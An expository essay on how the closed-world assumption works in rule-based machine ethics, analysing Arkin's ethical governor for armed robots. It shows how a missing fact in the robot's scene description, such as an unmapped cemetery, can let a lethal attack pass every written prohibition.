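# The closed-world assumption in rule-based machine ethics and why it does not guarantee safe lethal decisions

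## Closed worlds, moral rules and the law on killing in war

The closed-world assumption is a convention from database logic that treats whatever a record neither contains nor implies as false. The open-world assumption treats it as unknown. Designers of machines that reason about right and wrong have borrowed the closed-world assumption. In 2007 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed an armed robot that would treat lethal force as forbidden in any situation its written rules did not cover, and he called this a form of closed-world assumption.

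### Machines that follow moral rules

Machine ethics is the study of how to make a machine's own behaviour morally acceptable, as distinct from how people should use machines. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 49 papers describing 48 such machines and classified the designs partly by where the moral knowledge comes from. In a bottom-up design, the machine learns from labelled examples. Delphi, an example cited in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), learned to predict moral judgments from 1.7 million human annotations. In a top-down design, people write down the moral knowledge beforehand and the machine applies it. Hybrid designs combine the two approaches.

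Rule-based systems are the most straightforward top-down designs. They have a set of explicit rules, a description of the situation in a form the machine can process, and a reasoner, a program that applies the rules to the description to reach a verdict. Suppose a hospital builds a robot to hand out medicines. Its rule might allow it to give a patient a drug if a doctor has prescribed the drug and the patient is not allergic to it. The description is the patient's chart. The reasoner checks the chart for the prescription and any allergies, then returns a yes or a no. It has access only to the chart (the represented situation), not to the patient in the bed (the actual situation).

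An aircraft autopilot keeps passengers safe through engineering, with no moral premises in its program. A rule-based system has such premises in its program, where someone can read them. Much of its appeal is that its behaviour is predictable and an inspector can trace a bad verdict to the rule that produced it. But as Tolmeijer and colleagues point out, a rule that the machine must follow strictly needs an amendment for every exception, so it can grow extremely long. Rules can also conflict, and designers who rank them to settle the conflicts must assume they already know all the relevant rules.

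Engineers still build such systems. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) proposes one for robot arms, in which learned perception provides the input to a symbolic rule checker. It does so partly because earlier designs of this type relied on fixed rules that may adapt poorly to uncertain surroundings.

### Reading a record as complete

*On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) introduced the closed-world assumption with the example of an airline database that lists every flight and the cities it connects. If a user finds no entry showing that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, the user concludes that it does not. The user infers this negative fact from the missing entry, so nobody has to record it in the database.

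Ordinary logic does not license this step, as Reiter shows with a toy database of four teachers and three students. The database holds four facts about who teaches whom, including that teachers a and b both teach student B. If someone asks who does not teach B, the natural answer is c and d. But ordinary logic returns nobody, because the database does not state that c or d does not teach B. To get the natural answer by ordinary logic, someone would have to add the eight missing negative facts by hand. That is manageable here, but for a real airline the negative facts would far outnumber the positive ones, which is the practical reason for leaving them implicit.

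Formally, let DB be the database, P any property or relation, and c any object or list of objects it might apply to. Closing the world means reasoning from

$$\mathrm{DB} \cup \{\neg P(c) : \mathrm{DB} \not\vdash P(c)\}$$

The closed-world assumption adds "not P(c)" to the database for every basic statement P(c) that cannot be proved from it. If a statement is not an entry but follows from the entries, its negation is not added.

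The matching inference is called negation as failure. A program that tries and fails to prove p concludes "not p". Reiter notes the link to the programming languages PLANNER and PROLOG, in which "not" means "not provable". Unlike a valid deduction, a conclusion reached this way can be overturned by a new premise. If the airline adds a route, for example, the earlier conclusion "no such flight" no longer holds.

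The closed-world assumption can also make a consistent database contradict itself. If a database records only that a person is in either Boston or Vancouver, it cannot prove that she is in Boston, so the assumption adds that she is not. It adds that she is not in Vancouver for the same reason, and the two additions contradict the original record. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a consistent database built from Horn clauses, roughly one with no either/or statements of this kind. The theorem guarantees only that the database stays consistent, so its answers can still be false. For example, a timetable with a flight missing is consistent, but under the closed-world assumption it implies that the flight does not exist.

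Closing the world is sound when the record is complete for the question someone is asking. Reiter writes that leaving negative facts implicit "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". If we did not know whether teacher a taught student C, he says, we could not read a missing record as a no. He thought that most applications met this condition, which seems fair for the databases he had in mind.

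Whether a list is complete depends on the question, however. A university department's phone list may cover all of its own staff but only some of its outside collaborators. If the list has no number for a staff member, it is reasonable to conclude that she has none, but for a collaborator the right answer is "unknown". The entries don't show where the list stops being complete, and people know that from how the department compiled it.

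The timetable also suits the closed-world assumption because the airline that writes it decides which flights exist. When a flight is not on the schedule, that is usually why it does not fly. Most records, such as the list of allergies in a patient's chart, do not determine the facts they describe.

### Forbidden, permitted, obligatory

A moral reasoner also needs terms for stating its verdicts, and deontic logic, the logic of duty and permission, supplies them. In *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, Arkin, Ulam and Duncan require every constraint in their system for armed robots to have a logical form derived from propositional or deontic logic.

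The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out the traditional scheme, which takes "obligatory" as basic and defines the other categories from it. An act is forbidden if not doing it is obligatory, and permitted if it is not forbidden. Obligatory acts are therefore also permitted (a driver who must stop at a red light may stop at it). Acts that are permitted but not obligatory are called "optional". Every act is then exactly one of obligatory, optional or forbidden, provided that obligations do not conflict. If a set of rules requires both an act and its omission, the act is both obligatory and forbidden, so the categories are no longer mutually exclusive.

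Written rules can have gaps as well as conflicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a website storing its visitors' search data before any law dealt with the practice, when no authority had commanded, prohibited or explicitly permitted it. Standard deontic logic cannot represent such a gap, because it defines "permitted" as "not forbidden", so every act is one or the other. Actual legal codes do have gaps, so anyone who must act on a code needs a policy for cases it doesn't cover. For private citizens, the usual legal maxim is "everything which is not forbidden is allowed". The English judge Sir John Laws held that the opposite applies to public bodies, so a government department needs positive authority for what it does.

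### The law of war and its silences

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, governs conduct in armed conflict. It has never aimed to ensure a fair fight. *Out of the loop*, an article on autonomous weapons, describes it as a set of prohibitions, restrictions and obligations that balance a state's interest in fighting effectively (military necessity) against the interest in limiting harm (humanity).

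Much of the argument about armed robots concerns two duties under the law of war. *Distinction*, which Arkin's papers call discrimination, requires the parties to a conflict to attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians as such. *Proportionality* forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. No treaty specifies how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify.

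Rules of engagement, unlike the law of war, are orders from a government or commander on when, where and against whom a particular force may or must use weapons. They cannot authorise what the law forbids, but they are often stricter than the law for political or tactical reasons. A soldier's orders may therefore forbid him to attack a target that the law would let him attack.

States have argued since 1899 about how the law of war treats cases its written rules do not cover. That year, delegates at the Hague Peace Conference failed to agree on the status of civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. The large military powers wanted to treat them as irregulars liable to execution, and smaller states wanted them to count as lawful combatants. The Russian delegate, Fyodor Martens, read out a compromise. Where the written rules did not apply, people would still be protected by the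 principles of international law, drawn from custom, "the laws of humanity" and "the requirements of the public conscience". Versions of this Martens Clause have appeared in later treaties, including the Geneva Conventions of 1949.

The meaning of the Martens Clause is unsettled. Ticehurst (1997), in *The Martens Clause and the Laws of Armed Conflict*, lays out the competing readings. The narrowest is that the clause merely reminds states that customary law still binds them after they sign a treaty. A wider one is that an act is not permitted just because no treaty explicitly prohibits it. The widest is that the principles of humanity and the public conscience are themselves standards for judging conduct. The disagreement was evident when the International Court of Justice considered nuclear weapons in 1996. The United Kingdom accepted that the lack of a specific treaty ban did not by itself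 make the weapons lawful to use, but argued that a state's conduct must be permissible unless a rule in treaty or customary law prohibits it. Judge Shahabuddeen, dissenting, replied that the clause would lay down no norm of its own if it only pointed to rules existing elsewhere. The court's opinion left the clause's meaning unclear.

Even on the British reading, a machine programmed with only the treaty prohibitions is missing part of the law, because the law also includes custom. But none of these readings makes an act unlawful just because no rule authorises it. A robot that refuses to fire when none of its rules applies is following a default that its designer chose and that is stricter than the law.

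### Closing the facts and closing the permissions

The closed-world assumption can stop a robot from acting or allow it to act, depending on whether it is applied to permissions or to facts. Suppose a patient asks a hospital robot for a sleeping pill that no doctor has prescribed, and no rule authorises the robot to provide it. If the designers have closed the *permissions*, so that whatever the rules do not authorise is forbidden, the robot withholds the pill. Now suppose a doctor has prescribed penicillin and the chart has nothing under "allergies". If the designers have closed the *facts*, so that whatever the chart does not record is false, the reasoner concludes that the patient has no allergy and that the rule's conditions are met, so the robot hands over the penicillin.

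The shared name is justified because closing the permissions means applying Reiter's construction to the single predicate "permitted". If the reasoner cannot prove that an act is permitted, the act is not permitted, and by the deontic definitions it is therefore forbidden. But a designer could instead apply the construction to "forbidden". Then any act that the reasoner cannot prove forbidden is permitted, and the robot hands out the sleeping pill. Applying it to both predicates at once gives a contradiction wherever the rules don't settle an act's status, for the same reason that the traveller ended up in neither Boston nor Vancouver. Whether a closed-world system is cautious therefore depends on which predicates its designers closed.

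The two closures also differ in what could make them wrong. The hospital has authority over what its robot may do, so if it declares unprescribed pills off limits, they are off limits, much as a flight does not run if the airline never scheduled it. The policy may still be a bad one, since a patient may need such a pill, and Tolmeijer and colleagues observe that a decision not to act has a moral dimension of its own. But the policy cannot be mistaken about what the robot is authorised to do. Closing the facts makes a claim about the patient's body, which the hospital's rules do not determine. That claim is true only if whoever filled in the chart asked about allergies and wrote down every answer.

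A designer can choose one closure without the other. The hospital could forbid whatever it has not authorised without treating a blank field as a no. The rule would then require evidence that the patient is not allergic, such as a nurse's entry that she asked on admission and the patient reported no allergy. Some logic-programming languages provide two negations for this purpose, one that holds when a proof of p fails and one that requires a proof of "not p". With the second, a blank field leaves the condition unmet and the robot does not give the penicillin. Someone must then establish and enter a great many negative facts, which Reiter's convention was meant to make unnecessary. Until they do, the robot will withhold drugs that would have done no harm.

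Arkin's rule forbids lethal force unless it is explicitly permitted. The rule alone does not specify how the robot should treat a civilian who is missing from its description of the scene.

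## Arkin's rule and the prototype built on it

### The formal rule

Arkin published the rule in *Governing Lethal Behavior*, Georgia Tech technical report GIT-GVU-07-11, during a three-year project for the US Army Research Office. His final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), says the project aimed to survey opinion on robots that use lethal force and to embed an ethical code in a robot's controller so that the robot would act within the law of war and its rules of engagement. The 2007 report contains the theory for the second aim, including the closed-world rule in section 3.2.

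Arkin starts from a common model of robot action, in which a behaviour is a function that takes a stimulus, such as an enemy vehicle ahead, and returns a response, such as turning or firing. Several behaviours run at once, and the controller merges their outputs into one overall response. A situation $S_j$ is the list of stimuli reaching the robot at one moment. $P$ is the set of all overall responses the robot could make, and $P_{\text{lethal}}$ is the subset that involves lethal force.

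The designer's problem is to separate the acceptable members of $P_{\text{lethal}}$ from the rest, and the constraint set $C$ does this. Programmers derive the constraints in $C$ from the law of war and the rules of engagement. Each one is either a prohibition, which blocks a lethal response in a given situation, or an obligation, which requires one. The lethal responses that satisfy $C$ make up the set $P_{\text{l-ethical}}$. The other categories follow by subtraction:

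$$P_{\text{l-unethical}} = P_{\text{lethal}} \setminus P_{\text{l-ethical}}$$

$$P_{\text{permissible}} = P \setminus P_{\text{l-unethical}}$$

Every nonlethal response therefore counts as permissible, even if it is wrong for other reasons. For example, a robot that flattens a farmer's crops to get a better view has acted permissibly in this sense. Arkin acknowledges that his labels concern only lethal force, not ethics in general.

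Arkin then bans the robot from responding with lethal force in any situation that $C$ does not cover, and calls this "a form of Closed World Assumption". He is closing the permissions, as the hospital did when it forbade its robot to hand out unprescribed pills.

Arkin's definition requires $C$ to cover the law of war and the rules of engagement for every discernible situation the robot might meet. If programmers achieved that, no discernible situation would fall outside $C$ and the ban would never apply. Presumably he did not expect them to achieve it and meant the ban to cover whatever they missed.

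The word "discernible" limits the rule more than it may seem to. Since a situation is a list of stimuli, two scenes that produce the same stimuli count as the same situation under $C$. If a cameraman with a large camera on his shoulder and a soldier with a rocket launcher produce the same sensor reading, any constraint that covers one also covers the other. The formalism has symbols only for represented situations, not for the actual situation.

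### Five requirements for the controller

Arkin turns the rule into five requirements that a robot's controller has to meet:

- Ethical Situation Requirement: lethal action can occur only in situations that $C$ governs.
- Ethical Response Requirement: the robot carries out only responses that belong to $P_{\text{permissible}}$.
- Unethical Response Prohibition: the system cancels any response in $P_{\text{l-unethical}}$ or converts it into an acceptable one, unless the design already prevents the controller from producing it.
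- Obligated Lethality Requirement: before the robot uses lethal force, at least one constraint derived from the rules of engagement must oblige it to do so in that situation.
- Jus in Bello Compliance: the constraints must make the robot respect distinction and proportionality. (*Jus in bello* is Latin for the law on conduct in war.)

The Ethical Situation Requirement restates the closed-world rule as a design target. It applies to the situation, while most of the other requirements apply to the response, so a robot can meet those and still violate this one. Suppose programmers write constraints for a robot guarding an empty stretch of desert border, and the robot strays into a market town. A shot there might break none of the written prohibitions, because nobody wrote any about markets. It would still violate the Ethical Situation Requirement, because the constraints were never meant to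 govern a town.

The Obligated Lethality Requirement is stricter than the law of war. In the traditional deontic scheme, a permitted act may be obligatory or optional, and for a soldier, shooting a lawful target is often optional. Arkin allows the robot to use lethal force only when it is obligatory. Suppose a robot's orders require it to engage tanks and convoys, and it comes across a single enemy soldier on a bicycle. The law of war generally allows an attack on him, but no order requires one, so the robot holds its fire. In this design, the law of war can only forbid lethal force, and the obligation to use it must come from the rules of engagement.

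Arkin requires someone to have specified the type of target beforehand. This puts the robot in the position that Sir John Laws described for public bodies, which need positive authority for what they do. If permission alone were enough, the robot could fire at anything that no prohibition protected, and every omission from the list of prohibitions would add to its targets.

But the requirement removes the discretion that many rules of engagement give soldiers. Under these rules, soldiers *may* use force in certain situations, and someone has to rewrite "may" as "must" before the robot can act on them. A soldier who is allowed to shoot at a retreating straggler might let him go for reasons that nobody wrote down. Once shooting is an obligation, only a prohibition, a failed proportionality check or a human being would stop the robot.

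Obligations and prohibitions can also conflict, which is a general problem for rule-based systems. Arkin resolves such conflicts by letting prohibitions always override obligations. The robot can always comply by doing nothing, which the formalism treats as permissible in every situation. But doing nothing may not really be permissible. For example, a robot guarding an ambulance violates no constraint on lethal force if it holds its fire while gunmen close in on the patients.

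### Bounded morality and the default prohibition

Arkin aimed for "bounded morality" rather than a general moral reasoner. He took the term from Allen, Wallach and Smit's *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006) and uses it for a machine that keeps to moral standards within the situations it was designed for, which for his robot means the battlefield.

This narrowing makes the programming much easier. The designers need verdicts on only one type of act, and they can rely on law that states have already written instead of choosing an ethical theory. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, argue that the law of war and the rules of engagement are fairly clear about which actions they require or forbid, so a comparatively simple logic is enough. They think healthcare and more intimate dealings between people and robots would require deeper reasoning.

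A bounded morality needs a policy for situations outside its bounds, and the default prohibition provides one. The robot may use lethal force only if an obligation requires it and no prohibition blocks it. So if its designers have written no rule that applies, it doesn't fire.

The default also lets programmers add constraints one by one instead of encoding the whole law of war at once, which nobody could do. The robot starts with no authority to use lethal force. While $C$ is empty, no obligation can be true, so the robot never fires. Each new obligation then allows it to fire on a class of targets, and each new prohibition rules out some of the targets that the obligations allow.

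The order in which programmers add the constraints matters, however, because a new prohibition can only reduce the number of situations in which the robot fires and a new obligation can only increase it. If the programmers have entered half of the prohibitions and none of the obligations, the robot is harmless. But if they enter the obligation to engage enemy convoys on Monday and the prohibition that protects hospitals on Tuesday, then on Monday night the robot is more dangerous than it was with no constraints at all. The default prohibition makes the robot hold its fire when an obligation is missing, but it does not make up for a missing prohibition once an obligation applies.

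A default stricter than the law fits the majority view in an online survey by Arkin's project. Of the respondents, 66% favoured higher ethical standards for a robot than for a soldier, and 59% thought an autonomous robot should have a right to refuse an order it found unethical. The sample was not representative, since the typical respondent was an American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties with a positive attitude towards robots.

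### How the governor reaches a verdict

The 2007 report recommends several ways of building the requirements into a robot. Designers could write the constraints into each behaviour from the start, add a component that adjusts the robot after a wrongful act, or add one that advises operators about their responsibility. They could also add an ethical governor, which checks each lethal action after the controller proposes it and before the weapons receive the command. Arkin and colleagues built a prototype of the governor in 2009. They named it after the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine within safe limits. The governor sits between the controller and the hardware as a forced "second opinion" on lethal action, and in principle engineers could attach it to an existing robot.

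Each constraint in the prototype is a record that specifies whether the constraint is a prohibition or an obligation, which law or order it comes from, and whether it is active on the current mission. An operator can use this last field to override a constraint. The record also contains an English description and a logical form. The machine evaluates the rule's conditions using only the logical form. The system uses the English description to explain why it allowed or blocked an attack.

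In one of the published examples, the English description forbids attacks on cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science. The logical form forbids an attack when the robot has identified the target and the target is near a cultural landmark. It therefore protects anything close to a landmark, including enemy soldiers, whereas the English protects the landmark itself. The translation happens to err on the side of holding fire, but it shows that programmers make substantive choices when they encode a legal rule.

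The constraints that encode the law of war stay in long-term memory, and changing them requires two-key permission. The rules of engagement for a particular mission go into short-term memory.

When the controller proposes a lethal action, the *evidence generator* collects the available information, including sensor data, information about the target, the proposed action, mission data such as the boundaries of the areas where the robot may attack, and any outside intelligence. It converts this information into logical assertions, for example that the target is inside a designated kill zone or near a medical facility, and posts them on the *evidence blackboard*, a shared store that other components can read. The evidence generator recomputes the assertions each time the controller proposes a new action, so an earlier verdict does not carry over when the situation changes.

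A component called the *constraint marshaller* then retrieves the active constraints from memory and passes them to the *constraint interpreter*, which evaluates them against the blackboard. The prototype's interpreter is a logic program written in the programming language Lisp. Arkin and his co-authors say a more sophisticated reasoner could replace it without changing the overall design.

The prototype's constraints use propositional logic, in which a statement such as "the target is near a cultural landmark" is a single unit that is either true or false. The interpreter can combine such units with "and", "or" and "not", but it can't determine how near the landmark is or why it counts as cultural. The evidence generator, or whoever prepared its data, has already settled those questions, which are harder than the exact logical work left to the interpreter.

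The constraint algorithm runs only while three conditions hold: the robot has authorisation to use lethal force, military necessity exists, and someone has assumed responsibility. Within that loop it proceeds in a fixed order:

1. The target must be sufficiently discriminated. The perceptual system gives each classification, such as "combatant", a measure of certainty, which has to reach a threshold that people set before the mission. If it falls short, the robot may not attack, though it could manoeuvre to get a better look.
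2. Every active prohibition must be false. If even one is true, the governor suppresses the attack. If the reason is that a previously identified enemy has surrendered or is wounded, the system reclassifies him as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take him prisoner. In other cases it reports the problem and replans.
3. At least one active obligation must be true. If none is, the robot holds its fire and continues the mission.
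4. The attack must pass a proportionality check.

Let $D$ stand for sufficient discrimination, $F_1, \dots, F_m$ for the conditions of the prohibitions, $O_1, \dots, O_n$ for those of the obligations, and $Q$ for a successful proportionality check. Within the loop, the governor lets an attack through exactly when

$$D \wedge \neg(F_1 \vee \dots \vee F_m) \wedge (O_1 \vee \dots \vee O_n) \wedge Q$$

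is true. The prohibitions and obligations enter the formula differently. One true prohibition is enough to stop an attack, and one true obligation is enough to satisfy the third step, however many other obligations are false.

For the proportionality check, Arkin's group drew on the philosopher Michael Walzer. The traditional doctrine of double effect can excuse civilian deaths that an attacker foresees but does not intend, if they are not disproportionate. Walzer thought this was too lenient. Under his principle of double intention, the attacker must also try to reduce the harm to civilians.

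The *collateral damage estimator* implements this as a search. It starts with the most effective weapon available and considers the positions from which the aircraft could release it and still neutralise the target. It rejects any position that would violate a prohibition, then looks for the remaining one with the lowest estimated casualties and damage. If that harm is still too great for the target's importance, it tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon gives an acceptable result, the governor blocks the attack.

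A table sets the limit on harm by marking each combination of five levels of military necessity and four levels of collateral damage, from none to high, as permissible or forbidden. Only attacks with no collateral damage are permissible at the lowest level of necessity, but even high collateral damage is permissible at the highest, so this limit never blocks an attack on the most important targets. The prohibitions still apply to those attacks, and the robot still searches for the least harmful option. Arkin and his co-authors call the table's values purely hypothetical. No treaty supplies real ones, so anyone deploying such a robot would have to decide how many civilian deaths each level of necessity could justify.

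The 2009 version of the main algorithm goes directly from optimising proportionality to engaging the target, with no branch for a failed search. The accompanying text and the separate search procedure show that such a failure blocks the attack, and Arkin, Ulam and Wagner give a version of the algorithm with an explicit instruction not to engage if the search fails.

The last component is the *lethality permitter*, the gate between the controller and the hardware. If it receives a suppression message, it removes the lethal part of the command, and in the prototype the aircraft then resumes its mission. The planning system receives a list of the constraints the attack failed to satisfy, so that it or a human commander can choose another course. The design also includes a message telling the gate that an attack is permissible. The 2009 report does not specify what the gate does if neither message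 arrives, for instance because the interpreter has crashed. The default prohibition would extend to the hardware only if the gate blocked lethal commands in that case.

### Two simulated missions

Arkin's group tested the governor in MissionLab, its software for specifying and simulating robot missions. The 2009 report describes two scenarios in detail. In both, a simulated unmanned aircraft flies a set route and may attack gatherings of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two designated kill zones. The researchers set the controller to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have something to restrain. They say a robot in real use would probably also have ethical constraints in its controller.

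In the first scenario, the aircraft finds a muster of enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. Arkin's group based the scenario loosely on a real event in Afghanistan, where the US military refrained from bombing Taliban fighters at a funeral. The controller proposes an attack. The evidence generator posts assertions that the target is a muster, that the robot has discriminated it, that it is inside a kill zone, and that it is near a cultural landmark. The last assertion makes the prohibition on attacks near cultural landmarks true. The governor suppresses the attack and sends the reason to the planning system, which can inform the commander.

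Holding fire was the right result, and an inspector can read the reason for it. But the English text of the constraint does not mention cemeteries, so someone had to decide before the robot took off whether a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. The researchers sensibly decided that it does, and the governor held fire because of that decision.

In the second scenario, the aircraft identifies an enemy convoy with a hospital close by to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. The interpreter finds that no prohibition is true and that an obligation to engage enemy convoys is true, so the case goes to the proportionality check. The search rejects release positions that would damage the hospital, because they would violate the prohibition on attacking medical facilities. It also rejects those that would damage the apartment building, because the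 convoy is not important enough to justify that damage. It then finds a position that spares both buildings, and the governor allows the attack, although it may kill the people in the taxi. Every available position carried some risk to civilians, and the necessity table permitted a low level of collateral damage for this target.

Being near a cemetery protected the muster completely, whereas the convoy's being near a hospital only limited where the aircraft could release its weapon. The outcomes differed because the researchers included proximity in the cultural constraint, while the hospital constraint forbids attacks on the hospital itself. If they had encoded the hospital rule like the cultural one, the governor would have blocked the attack on the convoy at the second step, and the taxi's occupants would have been safe.

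The tests show that the logic runs as designed. The governor stopped an attack when a prohibition was true, and it looked for a less harmful way to carry out an attack before allowing it. The tests provide no evidence about how often a robot would attack wrongfully in a real war, because the researchers assumed accurate target discrimination and supplied the simulated world themselves. The work also remained a laboratory project. According to *Ethical Robots* in Communications of the ACM, it was unclear when, if ever, the US Defense Department intended to use the system.

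Neither scenario tested the closed-world rule. That would have required a case in which the robot had identified an enemy but no prohibition or obligation was true, so that only the default prohibition prevented an attack. A prohibition was true in the cemetery scenario, and an obligation was true in the convoy scenario. Based on the algorithm, the robot would very likely hold its fire in the missing case. A harder test would be a situation that the programmers had not foreseen but in which one of their obligations was still true.

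Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe a simulated mission in which the governor's estimate was wrong. It tested another component, the *ethical adaptor*, which restricts a robot after it has caused more harm than predicted. A simulated aircraft attacks an enemy unit after estimating that no civilians will die. Ground forces then report two dead noncombatants, and the aircraft detects severe damage to a nearby civilian building. The adaptor responds to such errors by raising a variable called "guilt". As it rises, the aircraft loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive. At a set maximum it loses them all until after a review, and $P_{\text{l-ethical}}$ becomes the empty set in the formalism. The designers were therefore planning for attacks that pass every check and still kill people they should not have killed. The adaptor makes a repetition less likely, but it can't act until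 the first deaths have occurred.

### The algorithm has no coverage test

The Ethical Situation Requirement allows lethal action only in situations that $C$ governs, but no part of the published algorithm checks whether the programmers wrote the constraints in $C$ for the kind of situation the robot is in. The algorithm goes from discrimination to the prohibitions, then to the obligations and proportionality.

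The robot won't fire if no obligation is true, so the obligation step already keeps it from firing in ungoverned situations, provided that a situation counts as "governed" whenever the conditions of some obligation are true in it. This handles the enemy soldier on the bicycle correctly, but it is a weak sense of "governed". An obligation such as "engage enemy convoys" has very few conditions, so it will be true in many situations that its author never considered.

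Suppose two armies agree on a ceasefire that allows their units to withdraw by road. A robot detects an enemy convoy driving away through a kill zone. Its programmers wrote the constraints for open fighting and did not cover ceasefires. The discrimination step succeeds because the target is an enemy convoy. The obligation to engage convoys applies, and none of the programmed prohibitions does. If the attack also passes the proportionality check, the governor permits it. Someone could still prevent the attack by withdrawing the authorisation that the outer loop requires, but this relies on a person, rather than the algorithm, noticing that the constraints no longer suit the situation.

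The prototype does have something like a coverage test for location. One of its prohibitions forbids attacks on enemy units outside the mission boundaries, so if the robot leaves the area its orders were written for, it can't fire. Designers could extend the idea by listing the circumstances that each set of constraints assumes, such as active hostilities or an evacuated village, and requiring the governor to confirm every item before it considers an attack. That would have stopped the robot in the ceasefire example, but only if someone had listed active hostilities and the blackboard's assertion about them was up to date.

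## What the rule guarantees and what a missing fact does to it

A test for active hostilities would depend on the assertions on the blackboard, as does every step the governor already takes. The constraint interpreter evaluates the situation as those assertions represent it and has no access to the cemetery or the convoy, so its verdict holds for the actual situation only under certain conditions.

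### A guarantee with four conditions

The default prohibition guarantees that the robot holds its fire if no obligation is true of the represented situation, or if any prohibition is, provided that the software and the weapon gate work as designed. This holds even if every assertion on the blackboard is false. But it means only that the robot acts consistently with its own description of the scene. If that description is wrong about the people the weapon hits, the robot can still kill someone wrongfully.

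Let $a$ be the actual situation, $r(a)$ its representation, and $V$ the function from representations to verdicts that the governor computes. The governor's verdict is then $V(r(a))$. The verdicts that matter most are the ones that let an attack through, since a robot that holds its fire kills nobody itself. Such a verdict is sure to be right for $a$ only if four conditions hold:

1. No relevant fact is missing from $r(a)$.
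2. The facts recorded in $r(a)$ are true of $a$.
3. The legal terms in the constraints, such as "cultural property", are applied correctly.
4. The constraints list every exception, and every effect of the attack, that matters.

The simulated funeral shows how the governor could allow an attack if any one of the four conditions failed, even if the other three were met. The governor blocked that attack, but it might have allowed it if the map had left out the cemetery or placed it two kilometres away, or if the programmers had decided that cemeteries are not cultural landmarks. If the fighters had instead gathered in an open field, under a local truce to bury their dead, a constraint set that left out truces would have contained nothing to block the attack.

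An attack can still turn out to be lawful when a condition fails. For example, a robot that mistakes a lorry for a tank may hit a lorry full of enemy soldiers. That attack would be lawful only by luck, which the rule cannot guarantee.

Arkin's closed-world rule deals with coverage, which is whether the constraints were written for the situation the robot is in. The four conditions concern rule fit, which is whether a rule's conditions are true of the actual situation and no unlisted fact defeats the rule. Good coverage does not ensure good rule fit. For example, the landmark prohibition was meant for cases like fighters gathered in a cemetery, but it fails if the cemetery is not on the map. Gordon Briggs of Tufts University, writing on machine ethics more broadly in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, set out to examine this interface between a robot's low-level perception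 and the inputs to its ethical reasoning.

*Governing Lethal Behavior*, a class presentation on Arkin's design (Briggs, 2010), quotes a passage from Arkin's 2009 book in which he doubts that an unmanned system can be perfectly ethical on the battlefield. He was convinced, however, that such systems could "perform more ethically than human soldiers are capable of". Soldiers miss facts too, so the possibility of a missing fact doesn't refute him. But his claim is about error rates, and a default prohibition doesn't show how often either robots or soldiers attack the wrong people.

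### Situations with the same description

The 2009 book kept the limit Arkin set in 2007. In the definition Briggs reproduces, the constraints must cover the law of war and the rules of engagement in "all possible discernible situations". A constraint set can fully satisfy this definition and still produce wrongful attacks.

Two groups of fighters can share one description, like the cameraman and the soldier with the rocket launcher. Suppose $a$ is a group standing in a bare field and $b$ is the same group at a funeral in a cemetery that is missing from the robot's map and undetected by its sensors. Then $r(a) = r(b)$, so $V(r(a)) = V(r(b))$. If an attack would be lawful in the field and unlawful in the cemetery, the robot must get one case wrong.

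Say the robot receives this reading a hundred times, from 95 groups in fields and five in cemeteries. The programmers can let it attack all hundred groups, including the five funerals, or none of them. New constraints wouldn't help, but a change in $r$, such as a better map, a second sensor or a report from someone in the village, would. Yet by Arkin's definition the constraint set has no gap, because a field and an unmapped cemetery are not discernibly different situations.

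### A cemetery missing from the map

The published prohibition on attacks near cultural property has the logical form "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark". Both parts were true at the simulated funeral. If someone deleted the cemetery from the map and changed nothing else, the evidence generator would still post the assertions that the target is a muster, that the robot has discriminated it and that it is inside a kill zone, but it would post nothing about a landmark.

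The result depends on how the interpreter treats a missing assertion. Arkin's group did not specify this, but a missing assertion probably counts as false. All the group's published examples of assertions are positive, with none like "no landmark nearby". The interpreter is also written in Lisp, where a search that finds no match ordinarily returns the value used for "false". What follows is therefore an inference from the published algorithm, as Arkin's group did not report a test of this case.

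If the missing assertion counts as false, the prohibition evaluates to "true AND false", which is false. With no other prohibition true, the governor goes on to the obligations. The aircraft's mission includes attacking musters of enemy soldiers, so an obligation to engage them is presumably active, and the case reaches the proportionality check. The collateral damage estimator tests the prohibitions again for each release position, but it uses the same map, so the attack passes again for the same reason. At the mission's level of military necessity, the table allows at most low collateral damage. If the fighters' families are also missing from the description, the estimated harm to civilians could be zero. The governor then permits an attack on the men at the graves, which it would have forbidden if the map had been complete.

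No component has malfunctioned. An inspector reading the log would find that the interpreter had evaluated every constraint correctly on the evidence it had. One missing entry can have this effect because closed-world reasoning, as Reiter showed, can break any query down into queries about single facts. That keeps the computation simple, but a wrong "no" about one fact is carried into the answer to the larger query.

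The same gap has opposite effects on obligations and prohibitions:

| Status of the condition | Obligation: engage if the target is an enemy convoy | Prohibition: do not engage if the target is near a cultural landmark |
|---|---|---|
| True | The obligation applies, so the attack can go on to the proportionality check | The prohibition applies, so the robot holds its fire |
| False | The obligation does not apply, so it gives no authority to fire | The prohibition does not apply, so it is no obstacle to the attack |
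| Unknown, counted as false | The obligation does not apply: **safe** | The prohibition does not apply, and the attack may go ahead: **unsafe** |

If a fact needed to trigger an obligation is missing, the obligation does not apply, and the default prohibition still forbids lethal force. If the missing fact would have triggered a prohibition, that prohibition does not apply either, and the default does not make up for it. Likewise, the default makes up for an obligation missing from the rules, but not for a missing prohibition.

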